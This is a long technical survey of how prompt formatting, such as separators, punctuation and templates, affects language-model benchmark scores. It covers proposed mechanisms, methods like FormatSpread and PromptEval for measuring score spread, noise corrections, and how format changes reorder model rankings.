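If even attention causes better answers, a tester should be able to choose a good format from the attention weights alone. Chen and colleagues tried this with a score based on the average position of the model's attention:

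*μ* = Σ (*t* − 1)/(*T* − 1) · *a*ₜ / Σ*a*ⱼ

balance = 1 − 2 |*μ* − 0.5|

Here *a*ₜ is the attention from the last token to token *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. The average position *μ* runs from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end, and the balance is highest when *μ* is 0.5. The formula is flawed because a model with half its attention on the first token and half on the last would get a perfect score, even though the score was meant to avoid that pattern.

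The team used the score to choose a delimiter, then replaced the spaces in half of each document's sentences with it. On a question-answering test with one relevant document among ten, accuracy improved for all four models. On LongBench-v2, which has 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts, overall accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.0 points, or one to five questions, which could easily be chance. So attention probably explains part of the effect when a model has to find something in the prompt, but there is little evidence yet that it matters much elsewhere.

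### Seeing where an example ends

A simpler possibility is that the model has trouble telling where one example stops and the next begins. Evidence on this comes from prompts to which Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator. With the hash sign as separator, the added line raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 41.5% to 61.8%. With the exclamation mark, which already worked well, it raised the score only from 65.0% to 69.4%.

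The added line doesn't change how common the separator is, so familiarity with the character alone can't explain the gain. Unclear boundaries can explain it, but scores still ranged from 53.7% to 69.4% after the change, so either the line did not make every boundary clear or something else also affects the scores.

### Punctuation as a store of context

Several studies suggest that models use separators such as periods and line breaks, which have little meaning of their own, to collect information about the preceding text. They can do this because a model computes an internal state for each token, a long list of numbers that can carry information about everything before that token.

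In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from the internal states of a single token. This worked best from punctuation and small words such as "the", and worst from nouns. Removing punctuation lowered the accuracy of four models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. Some of that loss may have occurred simply because commas and periods help show what a sentence means.

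Models also have internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that respond to boundaries in text. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several, including one that responds to periods, paragraph breaks, line breaks and bullets.

The study closest to the question of prompt format is *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024). They gave models four examples of a classification task, such as sorting news articles by topic. After the model had processed the whole prompt, they restricted which tokens in the examples the final question could attend to. Whenever it could attend to any of these tokens, they included the example answers. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B on six tasks.

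| What the final question could attend to | Accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|
| No exemplars | 36.0 |
| Content words only | 37.9 |
| Punctuation and function words only | 59.4 |
| Labels and line breaks only | 67.3 |
| Everything except content words | 67.0 |
| Everything | 70.7 |

When answering the final question, the model hardly needed direct access to the exemplars' content words, because it had already passed information from them to the labels, line breaks and punctuation. Changing these parts of the prompt therefore changes the tokens that hold much of what the model has taken from the exemplars, which makes it much less surprising that a separator can affect the answer. However, Bai and colleagues grouped labels such as "Answer:" with line breaks, so the result does not show how much the line breaks contributed.

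Not all models depend on punctuation in this way. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. At one layer at a time, they either set the internal states of periods and question marks to zero or kept only those states and zeroed the rest. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if accuracy collapses in the first case, and sufficient if accuracy holds in the second. It was both in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and in no layer of a Gemma model. GPT-2 is old and small, so its results may not carry over to the models people test today.

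### Formats inside the model

The model's internal state at the end of the prompt, from which it computes the first output token, also encodes the format. Sclar and colleagues recorded this state in LLaMA-2-7B for 1,000 questions in each of ten formats per task. They compressed each state from 4,096 numbers to 100 and trained a classifier to identify the format from those numbers. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks, compared with 10% for random guessing.

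We would expect a model's state to reflect the format, since the model has to continue the text in the same layout. To test how prominent the format is, Sclar and colleagues compressed the states to two numbers, so that the classifier could succeed only if format accounted for much of the variation between prompts. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.424 with the spread in task scores, and 0.555 when the prompts included five exemplars. Squaring these correlations gives 0.18 and 0.31, so most of the differences in spread between tasks remain unexplained. The scores also depended on whether the output began with the right answer, so some of the spread may come from badly formed answers.

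Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to connect these internal differences to the answer mathematically. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the model's states for two versions of a prompt, and let *π*(*y* | *h*) be the probability of the correct next token *y*. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

log *π*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *π*(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ ∇log *π*(*y* | *h*₀) · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

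The gradient ∇log *π* measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the state. The size of the difference can't exceed the product of two lengths:

|Δ log *π*| ≤ ‖∇log *π*(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

Liu and Chu used 12 prompt templates to test models of up to 4 billion parameters, measuring the distance between a model's internal representations of two versions of a prompt and the length of the gradient. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. They conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning further apart, whereas an image classifier they trained tended to bring pictures of the same kind of object together.

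The inequality only sets a maximum. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 70, the bound is 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But the estimated difference is zero if the change in state is at right angles to the gradient. The approximation is also reliable only when the two states are close, and the main finding is that they end up far apart.

The comparison with the image classifier also has a problem. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must be on a different scale, and it could grow from layer to layer only because the states get longer.

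In another experiment, forcing the two states to be equal at a chosen layer made the outputs more alike, as expected, because the later layers then start from the same state. This confirms that the difference in output passes through these states, but does not explain why the states differ.

They also found that in Qwen1.5-4B, small changes to spacing, letter case and punctuation moved the state further than replacing words with synonyms did, and typing errors moved it furthest. They attribute this to tokenization, since a typing error can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. This explanation fits the effect of the space before an answer letter.

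Liu and Chu also found that the template usually had more influence than the question on the correct token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. But a template that makes a letter a natural next token would raise the scores of all the answer letters together, so the highest-scoring option could stay the same.

### Copying the exemplars

Exemplars also show the model what its output should look like. Min and colleagues (2022), cited by Bai and colleagues, argued that exemplars mainly convey the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format of the sequence. A change in layout could therefore change how long a solution is or how it ends. This can affect answer extraction, as it may have for GPT-4-turbo, or the reasoning itself, if the model writes fewer steps.

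The last line of a solution may have the most influence on a model's answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models GSM8K problems with finished solutions in which every step was correct but the final line stated a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model gave that wrong answer, in percent.

| Model | Correct answer | Stated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 63 |
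| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 98 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 1 |

The smaller models could use the steps when there was no answer line. In a related test, Qwen2.5-3B got 58% right when Garcia removed that line, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. The position of the wrong answer also mattered. In one version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it was on the final line, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question.

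This does not mean that the models ignore reasoning when they write their own solutions. When Garcia interrupted Qwen2.5-3B after the first step of its own working and asked for the answer, it gave fewer than 4% of the answers it eventually got right. A person given a worked solution ending in "The answer is 14" might also reasonably think the task is to report the 14.

Garcia gave models a finished solution to the same problem, whereas exemplars solve different problems, so the connection to prompt format is indirect. The result still suggests that changing how exemplars state their answers, such as moving the answer to its own line, may have more effect than making the same change in the middle of the working. The effect should be weaker in larger models if they resemble Qwen2.5-32B.

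### The comparison with human reading

Park and colleagues' idea that a dense block of exemplars overloads a model is a hypothesis based on an analogy with human readers. Their experiments measured accuracy, which could improve for any of the reasons above, but did not measure overload.

The studies of internal states give some reason to doubt the analogy with human readers. People reading a text look directly at about 85% of the content words, according to research that Bai and colleagues cite, and tend to skip the small words and labels that their models depended on most. Chen and colleagues found that the most effective delimiters were often not the ones a person would find easiest to read. The analogy may still suggest good ideas for prompts, but making a layout easier for people to read won't necessarily help a model.

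### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations make predictions that a tester can check on a model with public weights.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Measure the probability the model gives each separator at the end of an exemplar | More probable separators give higher accuracy |
| Unclear boundaries | Give each exemplar a number, and keep the separators | Gaps between separators shrink |
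| Stored context | Stop the final question from attending to the separators | Accuracy falls, and the gaps between separators shrink |
| Internal distance | Measure how far each question's state moves when the format changes | Questions whose states move further change answers more often |
| Copying | Compare the length and last line of the responses, then change only the exemplars' last lines | The responses change in the same way, and accuracy changes with them |
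| Overload | Repeat the test with two, four, eight and sixteen exemplars | Clear separators help more as the prompt gets longer |

The experiments on boundaries, copying and overload also work on commercial models because they need only the written responses. The overload result would need careful interpretation, since a longer prompt also contains more boundaries for the model to miss.

The effects of familiarity and clear boundaries are especially hard to separate because people often use line breaks to mark boundaries. One way to separate them is to train two copies of a small model on prompts with exemplars, using a different rare string as the separator for each copy. If familiarity matters, each copy should do best with the separator it was trained on. Su and colleagues did something similar when they varied the separators during fine-tuning. The training did not help, and they suspect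 this is because their training conversations contained no exemplars.

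## Measuring how far scores move across formats

None of these explanations yet lets testers predict which format will lower a model's score, so they have to try many. They must decide which formats count, draw a sample of them, divide a limited number of model calls among the sampled formats, and summarize the scores. Two methods, FormatSpread and PromptEval, differ mainly in how they divide the calls. FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats, while PromptEval estimates every format's score from a few answers per format.

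### Which formats count

FormatSpread is the method that Sclar and colleagues built around their grammar of formats. The grammar treats a prompt as a series of fields. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text, and further characters join one field to the next. If the prompt lists options, each option also has a number or letter and a wrapper, such as a pair of parentheses. The tester decides which values each part can take. Sclar and colleagues used values like these:

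| Part | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Letter case of the label | as written, title case, capitals, lower case |
| Between label and text | a space, tab, line break, colon, double colon or dash, among others |
| Between fields | a space, line break, comma or semicolon, among others |
| Option numbering | 1, A, a, and three kinds of Roman numeral |
| Option wrapper | (A), A., A), A ), [A], <A> |

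Suppose the original format is this one:

```
Question: A bus carries 40 people. 15 get off and 8 get on. How many are on the bus now?
Options: (A) 25 (B) 33 (C) 47 (D) 63
Answer:
```

Capital letters for the labels, a dash instead of the colon, and Roman numerals in square brackets give a new format:

```
QUESTION - A bus carries 40 people. 15 get off and 8 get on. How many are on the bus now?
OPTIONS - [I] 25 [II] 33 [III] 47 [IV] 63
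ANSWER -
```

The three labels share a separator in the original, so the grammar changes all three together. It also excludes some unnatural layouts, such as a line break after each label when the fields share a line. Even without changing the separators, this short prompt has 108 formats, because three distinct letter cases combine with 36 styles of option label.

In the published FormatSpread experiments, line breaks always separated the exemplars, and the exemplars contained no written reasoning. The results therefore don't cover the effects of changing the separators between exemplars or between reasoning steps. Anyone who uses FormatSpread on a chain-of-thought test should add both kinds of separator to the grammar.

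The spread depends on which formatting values are permitted. Some permitted formats are unlike what most people would write, such as those with a double colon after the label or a period followed by a semicolon. Sclar and colleagues found such odd combinations in fewer than 20% of the cases they checked by hand, but the spread is set by the highest- and lowest-scoring formats, and either could be an odd one.

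A faulty format can distort results even more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested MMLU questions with four prompt variants that scored between 83.9% and 85.3%. The choice of variant accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. A fifth variant lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. If Messing had kept that variant and marked those responses wrong, the share would have been 70%. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Checking each format's parse rate on a few dozen questions would catch most violations.

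### Drawing a sample

Sclar and colleagues tested whether improving a format step by step could work, since it would take less compute than sampling formats at random. They made chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last. If accuracy changed smoothly, it would often rise at both steps or fall at both steps. It did so in about 33% of the chains, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

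Testing only the most influential parts of a prompt's format does not work well. On 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, swapping one separator between label and text for another gave clearly different accuracies in 22% of the tasks, and swapping the option numbering did so in 10%. Changing any other part did so in 1% or less, but those parts can still affect the score, depending on the rest of the format.

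The remaining option is to sample formats at random, but the tester still has to choose how many. Adding formats to the sample can raise the spread but never lower it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

### Searching for the best and worst formats

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each takes 320,000 answers. Most of those answers would come from formats with middling scores, which don't affect the spread. FormatSpread avoids much of this work by using Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best of many options when each test gives a noisy result.

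The method keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format. Beta(*a*, *b*) is a distribution over values from 0 to 1 with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it gets narrower as *a* and *b* grow. Every format starts with *b* = 5 and an *a* that makes the mean equal to the original format's accuracy. If that accuracy is 50%, every format starts at Beta(5, 5). The search then repeats three steps:

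1. Draw one random number from each format's distribution.
2. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
3. Add the number of correct answers to that format's *a* and the number of wrong answers to its *b*.

Here is how three rounds might go with three formats and batches of 20 questions.

| Round | Draws for A, B, C | Format tested | Correct | Its new distribution | Mean |
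|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48, 0.61, 0.55 | B | 14 | Beta(19, 11) | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.66, 0.60, 0.41 | A | 8 | Beta(13, 17) | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.65, 0.52 | B | 11 | Beta(30, 20) | 0.60 |

Format B gets more tests because it has scored well so far. Format C hasn't been tested, so the distribution for its accuracy is still wide and will soon produce a high draw. Format A scored poorly, so it will rarely be tested again.

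Half of the budget goes to this search, and the other half goes to a search for the worst format. The second search keeps all the counts from the first, but tests the format with the lowest draw each time. The tester should then score the two chosen formats on all the questions, because a format that leads after a hundred questions probably owes part of its lead to luck.

Sclar and colleagues compared three methods for estimating the spread in scores across 320 formats, with a budget of 51,200 answers, or an average of 160 per format. Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread, and dividing the questions equally among the formats came within 4 points. Upper Confidence Bound sampling, which gives a bonus to formats with few tests so far, was the least accurate, coming within 11 points.

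### Spreads on 53 tasks

With 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across 53 tasks, several models, and prompts with one or five examples. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

Sclar and colleagues then ran the search with 320 formats and 40,000 answers per task on two more expensive models. The table gives the spreads in points.

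| Model | Median | Mean | Top quarter of tasks | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 14.8 or more | 56.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 17.1 | 22.1 | 29.2 or more | 87.6 |

The LLaMA-2-70B row uses log-likelihood scoring, while GPT-3.5 had to write its answer, which counted only if it began with the correct option. Written answers gave larger spreads for the other models, with medians of 12 to 28 points across 10 formats, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller spread. Part of the spread in written answers comes from outputs that match none of the options. For the two Falcon models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid outputs was above 0.93.

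The largest spread also shows that a low score does not always mean a loss of ability. On a task with two options, LLaMA-2-70B scored 92% in one format and 4% in another. A model that could no longer do the task would guess and score about 50%. To score 4%, it must have selected the wrong option almost every time, as it would if it had misinterpreted which option to select.

These medians come from 2023 models on short classification tasks, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model's arithmetic score will vary. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of prompts from six multiple-choice tests. On average, the best and worst results differed by 1.6 points for GPT-5, 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.4 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. They compared only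 a few variants, and a larger set would probably have given larger gaps.

### Estimating the whole distribution

FormatSpread concentrates on the two extremes, so it gives little information about a typical format. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, proposed PromptEval to estimate the scores of all the formats in a set. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer with format *i* on question *j* is

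P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))

where *θ*ᵢ measures how favorable the format is and *β*ⱼ how hard the question is. For example, a format with *θ* = 0.5 and a question with *β* = −0.5 give a probability of 73%. Educational testing uses the same model for pupils and exam questions.

The model lets formats share information. If one format happens to get hard questions, the results of other formats on those questions reveal the difficulty, and the estimate can allow for it. The method has four steps:

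1. Choose a small set of format-question pairs, so that each format gets about the same number of questions and each question appears in about the same number of formats.
2. Collect the model's answers for those pairs and fit the values of *θ* and *β* to the results.
3. Use the formula to predict the probability of a correct answer for every other pair.
4. For each format, add the correct answers to the predicted probabilities and divide by the number of questions.

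Suppose a model answers 12 of 20 tested questions correctly in one format, and its predicted probabilities of answering the other 80 correctly add up to 44. The estimated score for that format is (12 + 44)/100, or 56%. The fit can also use features of the formats, such as the number of colons or line breaks, so that results from one format contribute to the estimates for similar ones. In most of the experiments, versions with such features gave the best estimates.

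Maia Polo and colleagues report that PromptEval can accurately estimate the distribution of MMLU scores across 100 templates using only as many answers as two ordinary single-template runs. They estimated the distribution separately for each subject. A subject has about 250 questions on average, so two runs yield about 500 answers, or 5 per template. An accuracy based on 5 answers has a standard error of about 22 points, which makes it almost worthless as a score for that template. The claim is about properties of the whole distribution, such as its median, and most of the information comes from PromptEval's statistical model.

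The estimates are less reliable at the extremes than at the median, so the extremes need more answers. The advantage over averaging each template's own answers shrinks when there are only 20 templates. Because the formula subtracts one number for the question from one number for the format, it can't represent a format that lowers accuracy only on long questions or only on arithmetic. The proof that the estimates converge to the true values assumes the formula is correct.

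Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 templates. The spreads were fairly small for the whole exam, compared with the 16 to 46 points that Su and colleagues found with their unusual prompts, but averaged about 10 points within single subjects. One of the best-ranked templates was one few people would think to try, with a comma after nearly every word of its instruction.

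### What noise alone produces

Even if all formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap between the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% in each of ten formats, and each format gets its own random set of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The expected range of ten draws from a normal distribution is 3.08 standard deviations, so the expected gap is 3.08 × 1.58, or about 4.9 points.

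| Formats | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected spread from noise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 7.9 |
| 320 | 5.8 | 9.2 |

The best score is also misleading. Messing gives the expected inflation from reporting the best of *K* results as the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws, multiplied by the standard deviation of the noise. For ten equally good formats, the expected maximum is 1.54 and the standard deviation is 1.58 points, so the highest-scoring format would look 2.4 points better than it is.

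Using the same questions for every format reduces the noise, as in a paired comparison of two prompts. Let *d* be the share of questions that flip between right and wrong between two formats, and *N* the number of questions. If no format is better in general, the part of each score's noise that affects the comparison has a standard deviation of √(*d*/2*N*). With 1,000 questions and *d* = 10%, that is 0.71 points, and the expected spread of ten formats falls from 4.9 points to 2.2. With *d* = 20%, the expected spread is 3.1 points.

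Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every format. Their median spread of 7.5 points for ten formats is well above these values, so the typical effect was probably real. GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4 points is less convincing because it comes from 320 formats, among which noise alone could produce a spread of about 4.1 points if *d* = 10% and about 5.8 if *d* = 20%. Format may therefore have had little general effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy on many of the 53 tasks.

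The MMLU results of Maia Polo and colleagues have a similar explanation. With *d* = 10%, 100 equally good templates would have an expected spread of about 7 points on a subject's 247 questions and about 1 point on all 14,079 questions. That would account for much of the contrast between single subjects and the whole exam. The differences within a subject are real for those questions, but a template's lead may disappear on other questions about the same subject.

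A tester can estimate the noise from the results without assuming a value for *d*. For each question, the tester shuffles the right and wrong results among the formats, then recomputes the spread, and repeats this a thousand times. Shuffling removes any general advantage of one format but keeps the difficulty of each question. If the observed spread is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. To measure the real gap, the tester can pick the best and worst formats on half of the questions and compare them on the other half.

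When a model samples its answers at random, two runs in the same format also disagree on some questions. Wang found that, in comparisons on the same questions, this random variation between runs typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Running one format twice shows how much of *d* comes from sampling rather than formatting.

### Range, standard deviation or quantiles

The spread is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of formats. A single outlier can also account for most of it, as one separator did in the study by Su and colleagues. The standard deviation uses every score and doesn't systematically grow as the tester adds formats. The three sets of ten scores below have the same spread.

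| Ten scores, in percent | Spread | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 60, one at 50 | 10 | 3.2 | 60 |
| Five at 60, five at 50 | 10 | 5.3 | 55 |
| One at 60, eight at 55, one at 50 | 10 | 2.4 | 55 |

Someone who picks a format at random has a 10% chance of getting the low score in the first case and a 50% chance in the second.

Noise inflates the standard deviation as well, but a tester can correct for it by subtracting variances:

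(true format SD)² ≈ (observed SD)² − *d*/2*N*

Sclar and colleagues scored 500 formats with LLaMA-2-7B on 250 questions per task and found a median standard deviation of about 4 points. If two formats disagreed on 20% of the questions, the noise would have a standard deviation of 2 points. Removing it would leave √(16 − 4), or about 3.5 points, so most of the variation would come from the formats themselves.

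Ten formats give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 3 points is compatible with a true value from about 2.1 to 5.5 points.

Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median score across formats as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no such skill might get. Estimating these quantiles requires many formats, because with only ten, the 5% quantile is just the lowest score.

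The standard deviation of scores across formats is the best default measure because it can be compared between studies that used different numbers of formats. Evaluators should also report the lowest score, since one very low score in a hundred barely changes the standard deviation.

All of these measures are based on accuracy, so they ignore changes from one wrong answer to another. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) proposes an index that reflects such changes. It measures how much the log-probability of the model's response to one version of a prompt changes under another version, then divides by the number of tokens in the response and averages over all pairs of versions. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 under the prompt that produced it and 0.4 under another, the change is |log(0.4/0.8)|, or 0.69.

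On MMLU without exemplars, Llama-2-7B had an index of 1.12 for template changes and 0.08 for spelling errors. The first figure means that switching templates typically changed a response's probability by a factor of about 3 per token. The index measures how much a model's output changes, so it can rise when a template makes the model write "(B)" instead of "B", even though the answer is the same. It therefore can't replace a measure of how much the model's score changes.

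### More formats or more questions

To report one average score over many formats, a tester has to decide how to divide the budget between formats and questions. Messing adapts a standard answer from generalizability theory, a branch of psychology that studies how exam scores depend on the questions, the examiners and the occasion. In its simplest form, for *F* formats that all use the same *N* questions, the variance of the average score is

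Var(average) = *σ*²_format/*F* + *σ*²_question/*N* + *σ*²_interaction/(*FN*)

The first term comes from which formats the tester happened to draw, and the second from which questions. The third comes from formats that help on some questions and hurt on others. With one run per prompt, it also includes the randomness of single answers. Adding questions does not reduce the first term.

Suppose scores vary across formats with a true standard deviation of 3 points, and the model gets about half of the questions right. Suppose also that the question variance is 0.20 and the interaction variance is 0.05, which corresponds to formats that disagree on about 10% of the questions. In squared points, the format, question and interaction variances are 9, 2,000 and 500. With one format and 1,000 questions, the variance of the average is 9 + 2,000/1,000 + 500/1,000 = 11.5, so the standard error is 3.4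 points. The table compares this with other designs.

| Formats | Questions | Design | Answers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | one format throughout | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | one format throughout | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | every question in every format | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 100 | every question in every format | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | each question in one random format | 1,000 | 1.8 |

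Testing with ten formats cuts the error in half, while using ten times as many questions barely reduces it. The design in the last row is the most efficient. It splits the 1,000 questions among ten formats, so it needs no more answers than the usual single-format test, and its error is almost as low as that of the design with 10,000 answers. However, each format gets only 100 questions, and no two formats share any, so the tester learns little about how the formats differ.

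When every question appears in every format, doubling the number of formats helps more than doubling the number of questions as long as *σ*²_format/*F* is larger than *σ*²_question/*N*. In this example, 9/*F* is larger than 2 for up to four formats, so doubling the number of questions helps more from five formats on. If the format standard deviation were 0.5 points, the first term would be 0.25 with a single format, and the whole extra budget should go to questions.

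The usual error bar leaves out the format term. In the second row of the table, a tester who computed the standard error from the 10,000 answers alone would get 0.5 points, but the real uncertainty about an average over formats is 3.0 points. Messing demonstrated this problem with AI judges that compared pairs of chatbot responses. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the intervals around the result of a single set-up.

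The formula also explains an apparent conflict between two results. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in correctness to changes in the prompt for most open models, while Messing's figure for MMLU is 2.7%. Their changes included typing errors, and because they ran each prompt once, their figure includes some random variation between runs. More importantly, their figure describes single answers, while Messing's describes an average over 200 questions, in which changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Averaging can also increase the share of variance due to format. In the example above, the general effect of the format accounts for 0.4% of the variance in single answers, but 78% of the variance in the average when the tester uses one format and 1,000 questions.

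The right formula depends on what the score is meant to describe. If only the benchmark's own questions matter, the question term drops out, and the score measures what NIST, the US standards institute, calls benchmark accuracy. The standard error in the example is then 3.1 points with one format and 1.0 with ten, and using more formats is the main way to reduce it. A company that will always use the same prompt can drop the format term instead, and Sclar and colleagues agree that one format may be enough in such cases.

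A small pilot can supply the variances. If ten formats on the same 200 questions have an observed standard deviation of 3.5 points and disagree on 10% of the questions, the corrected format variance is 12.25 − 2.5 = 9.75, or a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Messing used a pilot of 30 MMLU questions this way. The prompt variants differed so little that, according to the projections, it was better to add questions until all 200 in the pool were in use and then add variants. At larger budgets, this design had about half the error of a test that used all the questions with one variant.

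Repeating each call three times gave the largest error, 1.6 to 2.4 times that of Messing's allocation, because the repeats added almost no information. Repeats are more useful when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating only some tasks and using the disagreements between runs to set the width of the confidence interval. A tester could do the same in a format study by running a tenth of the prompts twice and spending the rest of the budget on new questions and formats.

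## Comparing models and methods when the format moves the scores

Testing two models with the same prompt can be unfair, because a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. Changing the format can therefore move their scores by different amounts and change their ranking. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and checked how often the format that scored worse on one model also scored worse on another. This happened in 57% of pairs for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and in 56% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. If the effects of format on the two models were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, it was only 61%.

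These percentages probably understate how much models agree on which formats are clearly bad, because many pairs of formats score almost the same and noise determines their order. Still, a tester can't assume that a format that works well for one model will work well for another.

### How often two models swap places

Sclar and colleagues also measured how often changing the format reverses the order of two models. When one model led by at least 2 points on a task, switching both models to another format gave the other a lead of at least 2 points in 14.1% of cases for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and in 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions in 76% of the reversals between the two larger models and 47% of those between the two smaller ones.

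When one of the larger models leads by 2 points, there is about an 11% chance that another format would give the other model a significant lead. A low p-value in the first format doesn't rule out this reversal, because it doesn't account for the choice of format.

These results are for single classification tasks, and reversals should be rarer in an average over many tasks or when one model is far ahead. The comparison also used a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B, which may have reduced its accuracy somewhat and narrowed the gap between the two models.

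### Can one character put any model first?

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* claims that the choice of exemplar separator can put any model in the lead. This is easy to check because the paper's appendix lists every score. The table shows how many of the 30 separators put each of the three smaller models first on MMLU when all three use the same separator.

| Model | Separators that put it first | Lowest score | Highest score |
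|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 40.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 30.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B never leads when all the models get the same separator. It comes closest with the closing brace, where it is 1.2 points behind Qwen. It can come first if the models get different separators, for example a line break for Llama (52.0%), a dollar sign for Qwen (40.1%) and a question mark for Gemma (30.8%). The figure that illustrates the claim shows one ranking per column, but its caption doesn't specify whether the models in a column share a separator. The claim holds only if they don't, and that makes it much less surprising, since almost anyone can make a model win by giving the other models worse prompts.

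The claim also fails if "any model" includes Llama-3.1-70B. That model beats the three smaller ones with every shared separator, and its lowest score, 64.2%, is higher than any score from Gemma or Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma's lowest score is more than 10 points above the highest score from the other two smaller models, so it ranks first among the three with any mixture of separators. On CommonsenseQA, no mixture puts Llama-3.1-8B first.

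The large reversal between Qwen and Gemma on MMLU still holds. Qwen led by 18.6 points when the separator was a colon, and Gemma led by 7.7 when it was a hash sign, which was Gemma's fourth-best separator and Qwen's second-worst. Gemma led with five of the 30 characters, including the line break, the most ordinary one, so a tester who used only the line break would have missed that Qwen led with most of the others. But these prompts lowered most models' scores well below the published ones, and the ranking may be steadier with an ordinary layout.

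### Rewording and leaderboards

Two studies from 2024 found that rankings also change when testers reword the prompt or rearrange the options. Both tested models that are now old.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left about 200 per task. They ranked up to 16 open models on each paraphrase and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 (full agreement). W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp came first of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

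The T0pp example is extreme because the team picked the two paraphrases that disagreed most, out of roughly 15,000 possible pairs. The team also tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions, so noise must account for some of the disagreement.

Changing a single word could reverse which model scored higher, though. When the instruction was to write a word that "omits" a letter, UltraLM-13B scored 62% and Flan-T5-XL scored 54%. With "lacks" instead of "omits", UltraLM fell to 19% and Flan-T5-XL rose to 81%. All four scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests one question per letter of the alphabet. UltraLM therefore led by only 2 questions with "omits" but trailed by 16 with "lacks".

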